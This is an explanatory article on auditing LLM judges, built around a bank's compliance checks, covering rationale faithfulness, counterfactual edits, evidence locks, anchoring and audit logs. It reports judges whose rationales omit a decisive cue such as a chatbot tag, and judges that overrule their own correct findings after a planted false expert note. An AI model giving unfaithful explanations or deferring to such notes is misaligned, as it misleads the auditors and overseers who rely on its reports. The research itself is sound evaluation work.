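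In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named "max" and "min". With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma claimed in 26 of 30 responses that it returns values from 2 to 9. When the system renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses. The arithmetic hadn't changed, so the names were a cause of the error.

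For each behaviour, an AI agent makes 5 to 15 such edits, at a cost of about one or two dollars, and then writes an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effect of each edit, since many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

For the savings message, the obvious edit is to add a sentence about the penalty. The auditor should also try adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length, in case the judge simply prefers longer messages. But even a clean result can mislead her if she tests only the reason that the judge gave. Suppose she tests the message with and without the "drafted by chatbot" tag, 20 times in each version, and gets these numbers of fails:

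| | Tagged | Untagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Penalty omitted | 19 | 3 |
| Penalty stated | 1 | 1 |

If she had edited only the tagged message, she would have seen the fails drop from 19 to 1 and concluded that the rationale was faithful. The top row shows that the tag mattered almost as much. The rationale included one real cause but omitted another, which she found only because she thought of changing the tag, and however many edits succeed, they can't rule out an influence that nobody has varied.

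These edits show which inputs affect the verdict, but not what the model computed to reach it. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity could help a Claude Opus 4.8 agent predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour of Gemma or a small Qwen model. None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions over reading the transcript alone, and the result was similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictors. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but in one tool's output, only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect came with an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour.

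Anyone who can query the model can edit the input and check whether the verdict changes, instead of predicting the effect. A bank that rents its judge model can therefore run this test without access to the model's internals.

### Predicting the next verdict

A good explanation should also help a reader predict the judge's verdicts on similar cases. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, the reader sees an input and the explanation and predicts the model's answer. In counterfactual simulation, the reader also sees the original answer and predicts the answer to a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is harder to pass by accident, because an explanation that only states the verdict doesn't help the reader predict the new answer.

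Mayne and colleagues used the second version. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Another model then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. They calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

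If explanations raise the number of correct predictions from 70 to 76 in 100, the gain is 6/30, or 20%. A negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse.

The test used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, including ones on employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. The two cases in each pair came from the same dataset and differed in at most two features. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which reduced the number of wrong predictions by 11% to 37%.

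Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help only because they contain sensible remarks about heart disease. They replaced each explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. The replacements helped less, even when the other model was stronger, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decision rules.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong after reading them. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve into the men.

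This result should worry the bank more than the average gain reassures it, because an average can justify some trust in a judge's explanations as a group but can't show that the rationale for any one message is faithful. If 7% of the rationales for the bank's 585 flagged messages were equally misleading, about 41 messages would be affected, and the bank couldn't identify them from the wording of the rationales. However, a wrong prediction doesn't always mean the explanation was unfaithful. Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer to each question, so some models may have answered inconsistently.

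People can serve as the predictor. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), both people and language models predicted answers with and without explanations. The bank could run the same test with its compliance officers. If reading the judge's rationales doesn't help the officers predict its verdicts, they aren't learning its rules from them.

### Triage of money-laundering alerts

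Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built several of these checks into a single pipeline. Banks' monitoring systems raise large numbers of alerts about possible money laundering, and an analyst has to decide whether to dismiss each alert, keep monitoring it or escalate it for investigation. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. Software collects a bundle of evidence, such as bank policy, customer details, transactions and similar past cases, and gives each item an identifier.
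2. A language model returns a decision and a rationale. Every paragraph must cite at least one item, and the model has to list supporting evidence separately from contradictory or missing evidence.
3. A program checks that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match them. If not, it sends the rationale back for correction.
4. The model proposes small changes that should reverse the decision, such as removing a link to a risky counterparty. A separate validator tests each change, and the language model runs again on the altered case.

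The main dataset contains over 16 million synthetic transactions and 20,000 alerts, generated by a statistical model of confidential data from the Danish bank Spar Nord. Torres and colleagues also used a simulator that plants known laundering patterns. Where the data had dates, they reserved the latest 20% of alerts for testing.

| | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence | With counterfactual checks as well |
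|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Suspicious alerts that it escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| Citations that exist in the bundle | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences that match the cited item | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Alerts with a valid reversing change | 28% | 41% | 58% |
| Correct response to removed evidence | 39% | 57% | 76% |

Retrieval made the largest difference. Without it, a language model did worse than a conventional machine-learning model of the transaction network, whose first two figures were 46% and 71%. The full pipeline did somewhat better than the conventional model and also gave analysts a written explanation.

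The citation figures show that the rationale is consistent with the file. A citation counts as valid if the item exists, and a sentence counts as supported if the cited item contains the same names and numbers. A rationale can meet both conditions even if the model based its verdict on something else. For example, it could correctly cite a €9,800 transfer when the customer's nationality decided the verdict.

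The last row comes closer to testing faithfulness. To pass, the model had to stop citing an important item after the researchers removed it, and adjust its decision or rationale in the expected direction. Even the full pipeline failed about one time in four. The score may overstate the model's faithfulness, because part of the test measures the program in step 3, which already rejects citations to items that aren't in the bundle.

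The figures for reversing changes have a similar weakness. A change counts as valid if it shifts the result of the validator, which is a set of rules or a separate scoring model, so the 58% partly measures how well the language model can predict another program's output.

Torres and colleagues don't name their language models, give confidence intervals, or include the description of the counterfactual protocol that they refer readers to. The checks come after the decision, and the procedure described has no step that revises it, so it's unclear how the checks could improve decisions by helping the model focus on relevant evidence, as Torres and colleagues suggest. No investigators reviewed the rationales, and Torres and colleagues accept that results on synthetic data may not carry over to a real bank. The design is worth copying, but the results are too weak to justify relying on the rationales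 it produces.

### From single explanations to a list of rules

The tests so far examine one verdict at a time. An auditor may also want a summary of how the judge decides in general. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, developed two methods for this at IBM Research. The first, CLoVE, explains single verdicts:

1. A second language model lists concepts that would support each possible verdict.
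2. LIME, a standard tool that estimates how much each word affected a verdict, picks out the most important words.
3. A language model discards every concept that those words don't support.

CLoVE's explanations have the form "because X, despite Y". For example, one judge wrongly classed the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. CLoVE's explanation was that the judge did so because of the severed heads and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context. The bank, or whoever wrote the criterion, can see from the part after "despite" which exception is missing.

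The second method, GloVE, combines many of these explanations into rules. It groups similar concepts and has a language model suggest a common label for each group. Another program estimates whether each concept implies the label, so "knife attack" could be grouped under "violence" but "cooking" could not. GloVE merges the concepts that pass this check and repeats these steps until the list is short enough to read.

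Gajcin and colleagues applied GloVE to two judges that detect harmful prompts, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's LlamaGuard, and measured how often the rules gave the same verdict as the judge. They compared it with GELPE, an older method that builds a decision tree from important words. Four of the seven datasets show the range of results:

| Dataset | Granite, GloVE | Granite, GELPE | LlamaGuard, GloVE | LlamaGuard, GELPE |
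|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| OpenAI moderation | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

The paper calls the rules highly faithful, which is too strong for LlamaGuard. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so a single rule that labels everything harmful would match a good judge almost perfectly. XSTest mixes harmful prompts with innocent ones that sound harmful, and there the rules' verdicts differed from LlamaGuard's four times in ten.

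High agreement also wouldn't prove that the rules and the judge work the same way. If a chatbot drafted nearly all the messages that omit the penalty, a rule about omitted penalties would match the verdicts of a judge that reacts only to the chatbot tag. Such measures assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason alike, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out. GloVE's rules also can't include a concept that the second language model never proposes.

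Gajcin and colleagues also tested whether the rules help people predict the judge's verdicts. They gave GloVE's rules to nine IBM employees and GELPE's rules to another nine, and asked each person to predict the verdicts on ten XSTest prompts. The GloVE group got 60% right and the GELPE group 58%, a difference of about two of the 90 predictions each group made, which wasn't statistically significant. The GloVE group rated its explanations as more useful than the GELPE group rated its own (p = 0.04), but these ratings measure plausibility.

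The study had no third group without rules, so it can't show whether either method helped. Gajcin and colleagues conclude that people struggled to understand the rules, but the rules were also part of the problem. On XSTest, even a reader who applied them perfectly would have matched Granite only 74% of the time and LlamaGuard 60%. A bank could still use such a list of rules to find suspicious patterns and then test them with edits.

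### Can a rationale serve as audit evidence?

Critics of rationales cite the hint studies to argue that an explanation can't be evidence of how the judge decided if it omits a decisive influence. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that this confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of operations, and no short text can list everything that affected the result. A rationale that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the reasoning accurately.

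They support this with three experiments, mostly on small models. In the first, they took reasoning that didn't mention the hint and replaced all of it with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one.

The second experiment generated many explanations for each question. When the hint came from a professor, one model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning him in at least one of 16 explanations. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with more attempts as a sign that single explanations are incomplete. But the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of attempts if a model ever mentions the hint. A model that mentioned the professor in one explanation out of eight would have an 88% chance, or 1 − (7/8)¹⁶, of mentioning him at least once in 16. The bank's file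 contains one rationale, which at that rate would omit the professor seven times out of eight. With hints in metadata, extra attempts made little difference for the small models.

The third experiment is the most interesting. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. Let P be the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = P(question with hint, original reasoning) − P(question, original reasoning)

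indirect effect = P(question, reasoning written with hint) − P(question, original reasoning)

The indirect effect was measured by giving each model the question without the hint, followed by the reasoning it had written with the hint. For the professor's hint, this reasoning made all three small models more likely to give the hinted answer, even though it didn't mention the professor. The reasoning therefore helped produce the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards.

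In the bank's case, the chatbot tag might lead the judge to write that a message sounds evasive, and writing that might then lead it to fail the message. The rationale would have contributed to the verdict, but an auditor reading it would learn nothing about the tag. The experiment answers the objection that written reasoning has no effect on the verdict, but it doesn't help an auditor who needs to know whether a forbidden cue influenced it.

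Zaman and Srivastava also admit that their automatic detector of mentions was poor. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the first experiment on explanations that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusion. They claim only that a missing mention doesn't prove reasoning is unfaithful, not that all reasoning is faithful. The critics they cite are more moderate than the dispute suggests. Several value written reasoning for monitoring but want further checks before anyone relies on it.

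A rationale that doesn't mention a cue is therefore no evidence that the cue had no effect, but a mention is more useful. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has argued that a model's working can be informative even when it isn't fully faithful, and Young's results support this. Searching only the visible answers found a mention of the hint in 33% of cases, and searching the working as well raised this to 88%. If the judge's working contains "a chatbot wrote this, so it is probably careless", the auditor knows which edit to try first. She still has to try it, because judges in the label-swap studies could mention a label without favouring either side overall.

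How much faithfulness matters depends on what the bank wants to prove. To prove that the savings message is misleading, the compliance officer can use the rationale to find clause 7 and check the message against it, because the breach doesn't depend on why the judge flagged the message. The rationale isn't enough when an employee asks why the judge flagged his message but passed a colleague's identical one, or when a customer has a legal right to an explanation of a decision. The bank then has to change the suspected cause and rerun the case, which it can do only while it still has the same model and the exact input.

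## Collecting the evidence before giving the verdict

A judge that decides first can choose reasons to suit its verdict. An evidence lock is meant to prevent this: the judge first writes down the evidence, software freezes these notes, and the judge must then base its verdict on them. For the savings message, the notes should quote clause 7 of the product terms and the promise that the customer can withdraw whenever she needs to. If the judge then failed the message for its "impersonal tone", the compliance officer would see that nothing in the notes supported that reason.

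Tapwal and colleagues built a protocol of this kind, called Proof-Before-Preference, and report that it makes judges much less sensitive to labels. Verdicts changed very little under the protocol, but it is unclear from the paper's measures and tables how much of this is due to the lock.

### Five ways to label the same texts

In the test, which used 1,000 documents, judges chose the better of two summaries. They almost always preferred a language model's summary to one by older software that copies out important sentences. The language model's summaries probably were better, so most of the tests used two summaries by the same language model, with one labelled as the older software's work. Two people compared 100 of these pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

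There were five conditions:

1. Blind: the judge sees no labels.
2. Truth: the labels are correct.
3. Flip: the labels are swapped.
4. Placebo: the summaries carry credible badges that say nothing about quality.
5. Reveal-After: the judge gives a verdict with swapped labels, then sees the correct ones and gives another.

When the same model wrote both summaries, even the "true" labels were wrong about one of them.

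The judges were five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr. Each used three procedures. In the first, it gave a direct verdict and a short explanation. In the second, it evaluated accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third was Proof-Before-Preference:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, without giving a verdict.
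2. The notes are locked, and the judge uses only the notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. The scores are combined into a ranking, and the justification must refer to the notes.

The published prompts are less strict than this description. The prompt for the second procedure asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the judge doesn't have to work through the criteria first. The Proof-Before-Preference prompt shows the labels next to the summaries, so they can influence the judge's notes. If a label leads the judge to write that a summary "reads like pasted sentences", the lock preserves that bias.

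### What the counts show

The most striking result was in the fifth condition, where 76% to 85% of direct verdicts changed after the labels were corrected, compared with 5% to 22% under Proof-Before-Preference. The table breaks down the direct verdicts, and its middle columns show how many times in 1,000 each judge preferred text 1.

| Judge | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Changed after correction |
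|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 85% |
| Llama | 470 | 860 | 760 | 78% |
| Mistral | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76% |
| Qwen | 460 | 750 | 750 | 83% |
| Zephyr | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 82% |

The paper's main measure of label influence compares these counts with the blind condition. It counts only increases:

anchoring score = increase for the favoured text / (increase for the favoured text + increase for the other text + increase in ties)

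The score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how many verdicts changed. With true labels, Llama's direct verdicts for text 1 rose from 470 to 860, which gives a score of 1.00. Under Proof-Before-Preference, its verdicts for text 1 rose from 37 to 42, while ties and verdicts for text 2 fell, so the raw counts again give 1.00. The protocol's highest published score, 0.77 for Qwen, comes from a rise of only ten verdicts in 1,000.

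Direct verdicts score 1.00 with true labels and about 0 with swapped ones. If the labels determined the verdicts, swapping them should have moved the judges to text 2, but three of the five judges have exactly the same counts in both conditions. The same scores would arise if the judges shifted toward the first text whenever they saw a label, whatever it said.

Alternatively, if "text 1" in the table means the text labelled as a language model's, the judges followed that label whichever text carried it. The paper doesn't settle this, because its main text describes the influence of swapped labels on direct verdicts as negligible, while its appendix describes the same counts as strong anchoring. The changes after correction fit this second explanation better, since a judge that follows a label should change its verdict when the label moves. Running each pair in both orders and with both sets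 of labels could separate the two explanations.

Some verdicts probably changed only because the judge had to answer again. Under Proof-Before-Preference, Gemma called 923 of 1,000 pairs ties when the labels were swapped, and 22% of its verdicts changed after the correction. So at least 143 ties must have become preferences, although Gemma produced only 75 preferences when given the true labels from the start. Tapwal and colleagues describe no control in which the judge answered twice with the same labels.

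One of the tables also seems to contain a copying error. It lists swapped labels as moving 66.6% of Qwen's verdicts toward the favoured text when the judge used set criteria, but the raw counts fell from 104 to 42. The 66.6% exactly matches the rise from 104 to 770 in the badge condition, and the figures for Llama and Zephyr also match their badge-condition results.

### Ties, padding and rewritten explanations

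Proof-Before-Preference kept verdicts steady. Gemma returned ties for 937 pairs without labels, 925 with true labels, 923 with swapped labels and 928 with badges. According to the two people who checked a sample, a tie was the right answer for most of these pairs. The direct judges never returned a tie in these conditions, even though their prompt allowed it.

But a judge that called every pair a tie without reading it would score perfectly on every measure of verdict movement in the paper. The protocol's whole-point scores may also be too coarse to show small effects. If a label makes a summary seem slightly better, but not enough to raise any score by a point, the pair remains a tie. The protocol could miss a small difference in quality in the same way. The paper doesn't report how often the protocol picks the better summary when one is clearly better, and the bank's pass-or-fail verdicts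 don't allow ties.

The researchers also padded one summary with redundant text, and in a separate test made its tone more confident. Judges using set criteria without a lock did worse than those giving direct verdicts, with anchoring scores of 0.90 to 0.97 compared with 0.35 to 0.70. Scores under Proof-Before-Preference were at most 0.18. The actual shifts were much closer: 8 to 14 percentage points with set criteria, 4 to 11 with direct verdicts and 0 to 2 with the protocol. Without confidence intervals, it's hard to tell how much of the difference between set criteria and direct verdicts is real.

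The measures of explanations have problems of their own. To see how much a judge rewrites its explanation when the verdict stays the same, Tapwal and colleagues convert both explanations into lists of numbers and calculate their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions:

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The reported drift of about 0.78 implies a similarity of 1 − 2 × 0.78 = −0.56, but two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should not be nearly opposite in meaning. The padding test's drift of 0.08 to 0.28 implies much more believable similarities, between 0.44 and 0.84. The 0.78 may be on a different scale, such as the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount.

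A second measure is how often an explanation's wording is closer to the favoured label than to the other one. Mistral had the highest score, about 0.43, so even its explanations were usually closer to the other label. Without the same measurement for unlabelled pairs, these scores aren't evidence that labels changed the wording.

### When the notes replace the text

Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested evidence locks on stronger judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, using 1,500 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. In the locked version, one call to the model wrote evidence about both answers without choosing a winner, and a second call gave the verdict from those notes alone. Singh compared this with a structured version, in which a single call listed the criteria and evidence and then gave a verdict with both answers still available.

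| | Sonnet 4.5, structured | Sonnet 4.5, locked | GPT-5, structured | GPT-5, locked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreement with people | 76.0% | 71.7% | 75.6% | 70.0% |

The lock also made the judges less consistent. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict more often than with structured judging, by 9.5 percentage points for Sonnet and 8 points for GPT-5. The confidence intervals for all these differences exclude zero. A third version, in which the judge wrote notes on each answer separately, also did worse than ordinary judging.

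Structured judging was about as accurate as ordinary judging, so asking for evidence did no harm. The likely problem is that notes leave things out. Suppose the judge's notes on the savings message record the 5% rate but not clause 7. The judge could still notice the penalty if it had the product terms in view when giving its verdict, but not if it had only the notes. Singh acknowledges, however, that the experiment changed several things at once by adding a call, freezing the notes and removing the original answers.

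The results don't directly contradict those for Proof-Before-Preference, because Singh didn't test labels and every pair had a preferred answer. Ties counted as wrong, so a protocol that produces many ties would do badly. A lock might still keep labels from influencing a judge but make it somewhat less accurate, though neither study measures both effects.

That protection would also be expensive. Sonnet wrote an average of 1,864 tokens per structured judgement and 4,183 with the lock. At 10,000 judgements a month, the bank would pay for about 23 million extra tokens. Singh recommends keeping the notes for review while letting the judge see the original texts when it decides, which the bank could do in a single call.

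Another option is to freeze the rubric instead of the notes. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes RULERS, a system that stores each version of the criteria unchanged and requires cited evidence for every score. This keeps the standard the same across messages while still letting the judge see the product terms.

### Judges that find the evidence and overrule it

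An evidence lock relies on a judge giving the right verdict once it has the right evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this with judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed its task. They added a false note that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

The note reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and dataset. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been transferred, then failed the work because the supposed expert had failed it. The judge likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overruled itself in 67% of these reversals for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.7. These shares are less certain than the reversals themselves because three language models, including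 Opus 4.7, classified the errors by majority vote.

Brown and colleagues then tried to reduce Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals. A checklist that required specific evidence for each criterion reduced them only from 18% to 16%. One sentence telling the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced them to 5%. That sentence was written with a known kind of note in mind, so it may work less well against other cues.

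The warning also made the judge less likely to follow useful notes. When Sonnet's original verdict was wrong, a note pointing to the right answer corrected it 30% of the time without the warning and 12% with it. But the warning still helps a judge that is usually right. If the judge gets 90 of 100 verdicts right and a note contradicts each verdict, the notes would overturn about 16 correct verdicts and fix three wrong ones without the warning. With the warning, they would overturn four or five and fix about one. At these rates, the warning helps whenever the judge is right more than about 58% of the time.

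### Hiding earlier verdicts and swapping the order

Removing the note is safer than asking the judge to ignore it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues at Infobip, a business-messaging company, studied a common source of such notes, the results of earlier checks. They used 441 compliance-system messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting or prohibited.

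An older model had misclassified 222 of these messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when the prompt left out the older model's label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. On the other 219 messages, which the older model had classified correctly, adding a wrong label to the prompt lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. If the bank uses a second judge to check the first, it should therefore withhold the first judge's verdict from the second.

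On those 219 messages, a warning to ignore earlier results kept accuracy at 74.4% with or without the wrong label. But in a separate test on one summary, the same warning didn't reduce the effect of a low earlier score, and analysing each criterion separately made the effect larger. That analysis used 17.7% more tokens, and the warning used 6.2% more. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that leaving irrelevant information out is the direct safeguard. Like stripping out a tag, this takes almost no extra work but leaves any cues within the message itself.

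Even when labels are hidden, a judge can favour a text for its position, as the hiring judges did. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of calls, and recording a tie or asking a person if the preference changes. With ordinary judging in Singh's study, 10.9% of Sonnet's verdicts and 8.3% of GPT-5's changed with the order, so the bank would have to send roughly one pair in ten to a person. Swapping the order can't detect bias caused by a label that stays attached to the same text, because the judge can favour that text in both positions. It also doesn't apply when the bank checks a single message.

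### Why nine judges can count as two

A panel of judges should cancel out individual errors, but only if its members make different errors. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries roughly as much information as this number of independent judges:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Its majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

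The correct answer in that study was the majority view of 100 people, and many items were ambiguous, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But shared errors also appear with newer models on other tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. On one benchmark, they averaged 92% accuracy, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Although the three judges came from different companies, they provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

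Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones and got the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges. On the same benchmark, this larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second benchmark, the larger panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. The bank would need experts to label some of its own messages to find out which panel works better on them.

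Each extra judge normally adds the cost of another call, but a panel of small models can cost less than one large model. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) cites a study in which such a panel beat a single leading judge and cost up to seven times less. A panel can still fail badly if its members share a bias. If every judge is harsher on messages tagged as a chatbot's work, adding more such judges only makes the wrong verdict look better supported. The bank can use disagreement between judges to select messages for human review, but it should still sample messages on which they agree.

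### Findings that a person can check

Another approach is to give the person who makes the final decision separate findings to check. Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Rules*, developed a system called CALLM for checking companies' statements under Australia's Modern Slavery Act, which requires them to report on slavery risks in their operations and supply chains. CALLM reads a sentence and its context, applies a short list of rules for one reporting criterion, and explains how the sentence meets or fails them before answering yes or no. A human verifier has to review each finding and make the decision. The researchers don't ask readers to trust CALLM's explanation as an account of how the model reached its answer.

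CALLM is a small language model with 3 billion parameters. Its training rewarded correct answers, the right format and explanations that followed the rules. A second language model, the Compliance Alignment Judge, scored the explanations.

CALLM had an average F1 score of 0.639 over nine criteria, compared with 0.617 for GPT-4o with three worked examples. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into a score from 0 to 1. The same small model trained without the judge's scores reached 0.559, so scoring the explanations seems to have improved the answers too. But CALLM had the best result on only four criteria. It did much better than GPT-4o on descriptions of slavery risks (0.712 against 0.450) and worse on whether the right body had approved the statement (0.786 against 0.843). Without further training, it also scored 0.620 on British statements and 0.617 on Canadian ones, compared with 0.573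 and 0.614 for GPT-4o.

The evidence that CALLM's explanations are better is less convincing. The Compliance Alignment Judge gave CALLM an average score of 0.74 and GPT-4o 0.53, but CALLM had been trained to score well with that judge. Five volunteers, two of whom knew the subject, judged which output in each of 54 pairs followed the rules better, and chose CALLM's in 74.1% of their 270 votes. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether CALLM's findings helped anyone catch more errors or work faster.

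One of the paper's success stories shows why a person still has to check the findings. The rules distinguish between action on slavery cases that a company has reported and plans for cases that might occur. One company wrote that its compliance staff investigate violations of its code and can dismiss employees. CALLM correctly classified this sentence as remediation, but its explanation described the sentence as being about the handling of existing cases, although it mentions no case of slavery. The Compliance Alignment Judge scored the explanation 0.9 out of 1. A verifier who compared the finding with the rule and the sentence could spot the mistake.

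The bank could use this format without training a model. For the savings message, one finding would be that the 5% rate matches the product table, and another that the message promises free withdrawal while clause 7 imposes a penalty. The officer could check each finding against the quoted text. Experts would have to write the rules and keep them current, and the officer would need time to read every finding. The findings would also miss any kind of misleading statement that the rules don't cover.

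## Records that let a third party check a verdict

Suppose the judge fails the savings message, a compliance officer confirms the verdict, and the employee who sent it appeals a year later because a colleague's identical message passed. An auditor can settle the appeal only if the bank still has both inputs, with any labels attached to them, and a record of which judge evaluated them. ISO/IEC's draft international standard on AI logs, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defines auditability similarly, as the ability to collect and provide the evidence an audit needs.

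*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the underwriters later call unsuitable. Investigators need to know which version of the model was answering customers that day, which prompt and settings it used, who had approved it, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations, these facts are scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and emails. Ojewale and colleagues propose a single log of technical changes and the human decisions that allowed them.

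### A sample record

For the savings message, the bank's record could look like this:

| Field | What the bank stores | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Message 4127, judged on 14 September 2026 at 10:42:07 UTC | Whether this is the disputed verdict |
| Message | "Your savings account pays 5%, and you can withdraw the money whenever you need it." | Whether the verdict is correct |
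| Labels | "Drafted by chatbot" | Whether a cue could have affected the verdict |
| Retrieved documents | Savings terms, version 12, in full | Whether the judge had the evidence it needed |
| Rubric | Version 3.2, question 2: "Does the message promise a benefit but omit a condition attached to it?" | Which standard the judge applied |
| Prompt | The full text as sent, including worked examples | Whether the instructions or examples favoured one verdict |
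| Model and settings | The supplier's dated model name, temperature 0, limit of 500 tokens | Whether a rerun uses the same judge, and so whether the verdict repeats |
| Raw reply | "Promises free withdrawal, but clause 7 deducts 90 days' interest in the first year. Answer: yes." | Whether the stated reason is true, and which edit would test it |
| Parser result | Parser 1.4 read "yes" and recorded a fail | Whether the software misread the reply |
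| Threshold | Flag the message if any question fails | Why the message went to a person |
| Reviewer's action | Officer 12 opened it on 15 September at 09:14 and confirmed it at 09:20: "Penalty omitted, checked against clause 7" | Whether a person looked at the evidence |

The bank should store the prompt exactly as the judge received it. If it stores only a template and the inputs that fill it, an auditor has to trust that today's software would assemble them the same way last year's did. The bank should also store the text of the product terms, because a link to its website leads to whatever terms apply now.

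Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. If each record takes 50 kilobytes, a month of 10,000 messages takes up 500 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. Searching the log gets harder as it grows. Ojewale and colleagues point out that a busy system can produce millions of records, so auditors need software to search and summarise them.

The log kept by Ojewale and colleagues' demonstration software wouldn't be enough for the appeal. For each live request, it stores the response time, an optional short preview, and hashes of the request and the reply. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text. It can confirm that a text someone produces later is the original, but nobody can recover the text from it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the log point to fuller records under tighter access controls, which are essential for a judge.

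### Versions and approvals

The label "Rubric 3.2" helps an auditor only if the bank has kept that version and can show when it replaced version 3.1. The bank therefore needs a second kind of record for every change to the rubric, prompt, model, parser or threshold. Ojewale and colleagues say this record should include the person responsible, the reason for the change, the uses it covers and the supporting test results. They distinguish ordinary approvals from waivers, which allow an exception under stated conditions. If the bank needed a new judge before its experts had finished testing it, a manager could sign a waiver that expires after 30 days.

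Software can enforce some of these rules. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a high-risk system in which an approval must exist before any deployment. At the bank, the program that installs a new rubric could first check for the approval and stop if there is none.

A bank that uses a supplier's model as its judge also depends on the supplier's records, which the supplier may not want to share. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the supplier publish a signed reference to the relevant entry in its log, with the model's version and a few other details that are harmless to disclose. The bank can store that reference in its own record, and an auditor can later ask the supplier to match it to the log entry.

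### Reading, rerunning and changing one thing

The auditor can read the two employees' records in a few minutes. She can confirm that clause 7 contradicts the message, that the parser read the reply correctly, and that the officer checked the right clause. She also sees that the colleague's message carried the tag "drafted by employee" and that the judge answered "no" to the same question, so the fail was correct and the pass was wrong. The tag is a likely cause, but she can't tell from the records whether it changed the answer or whether the judge varied between runs.

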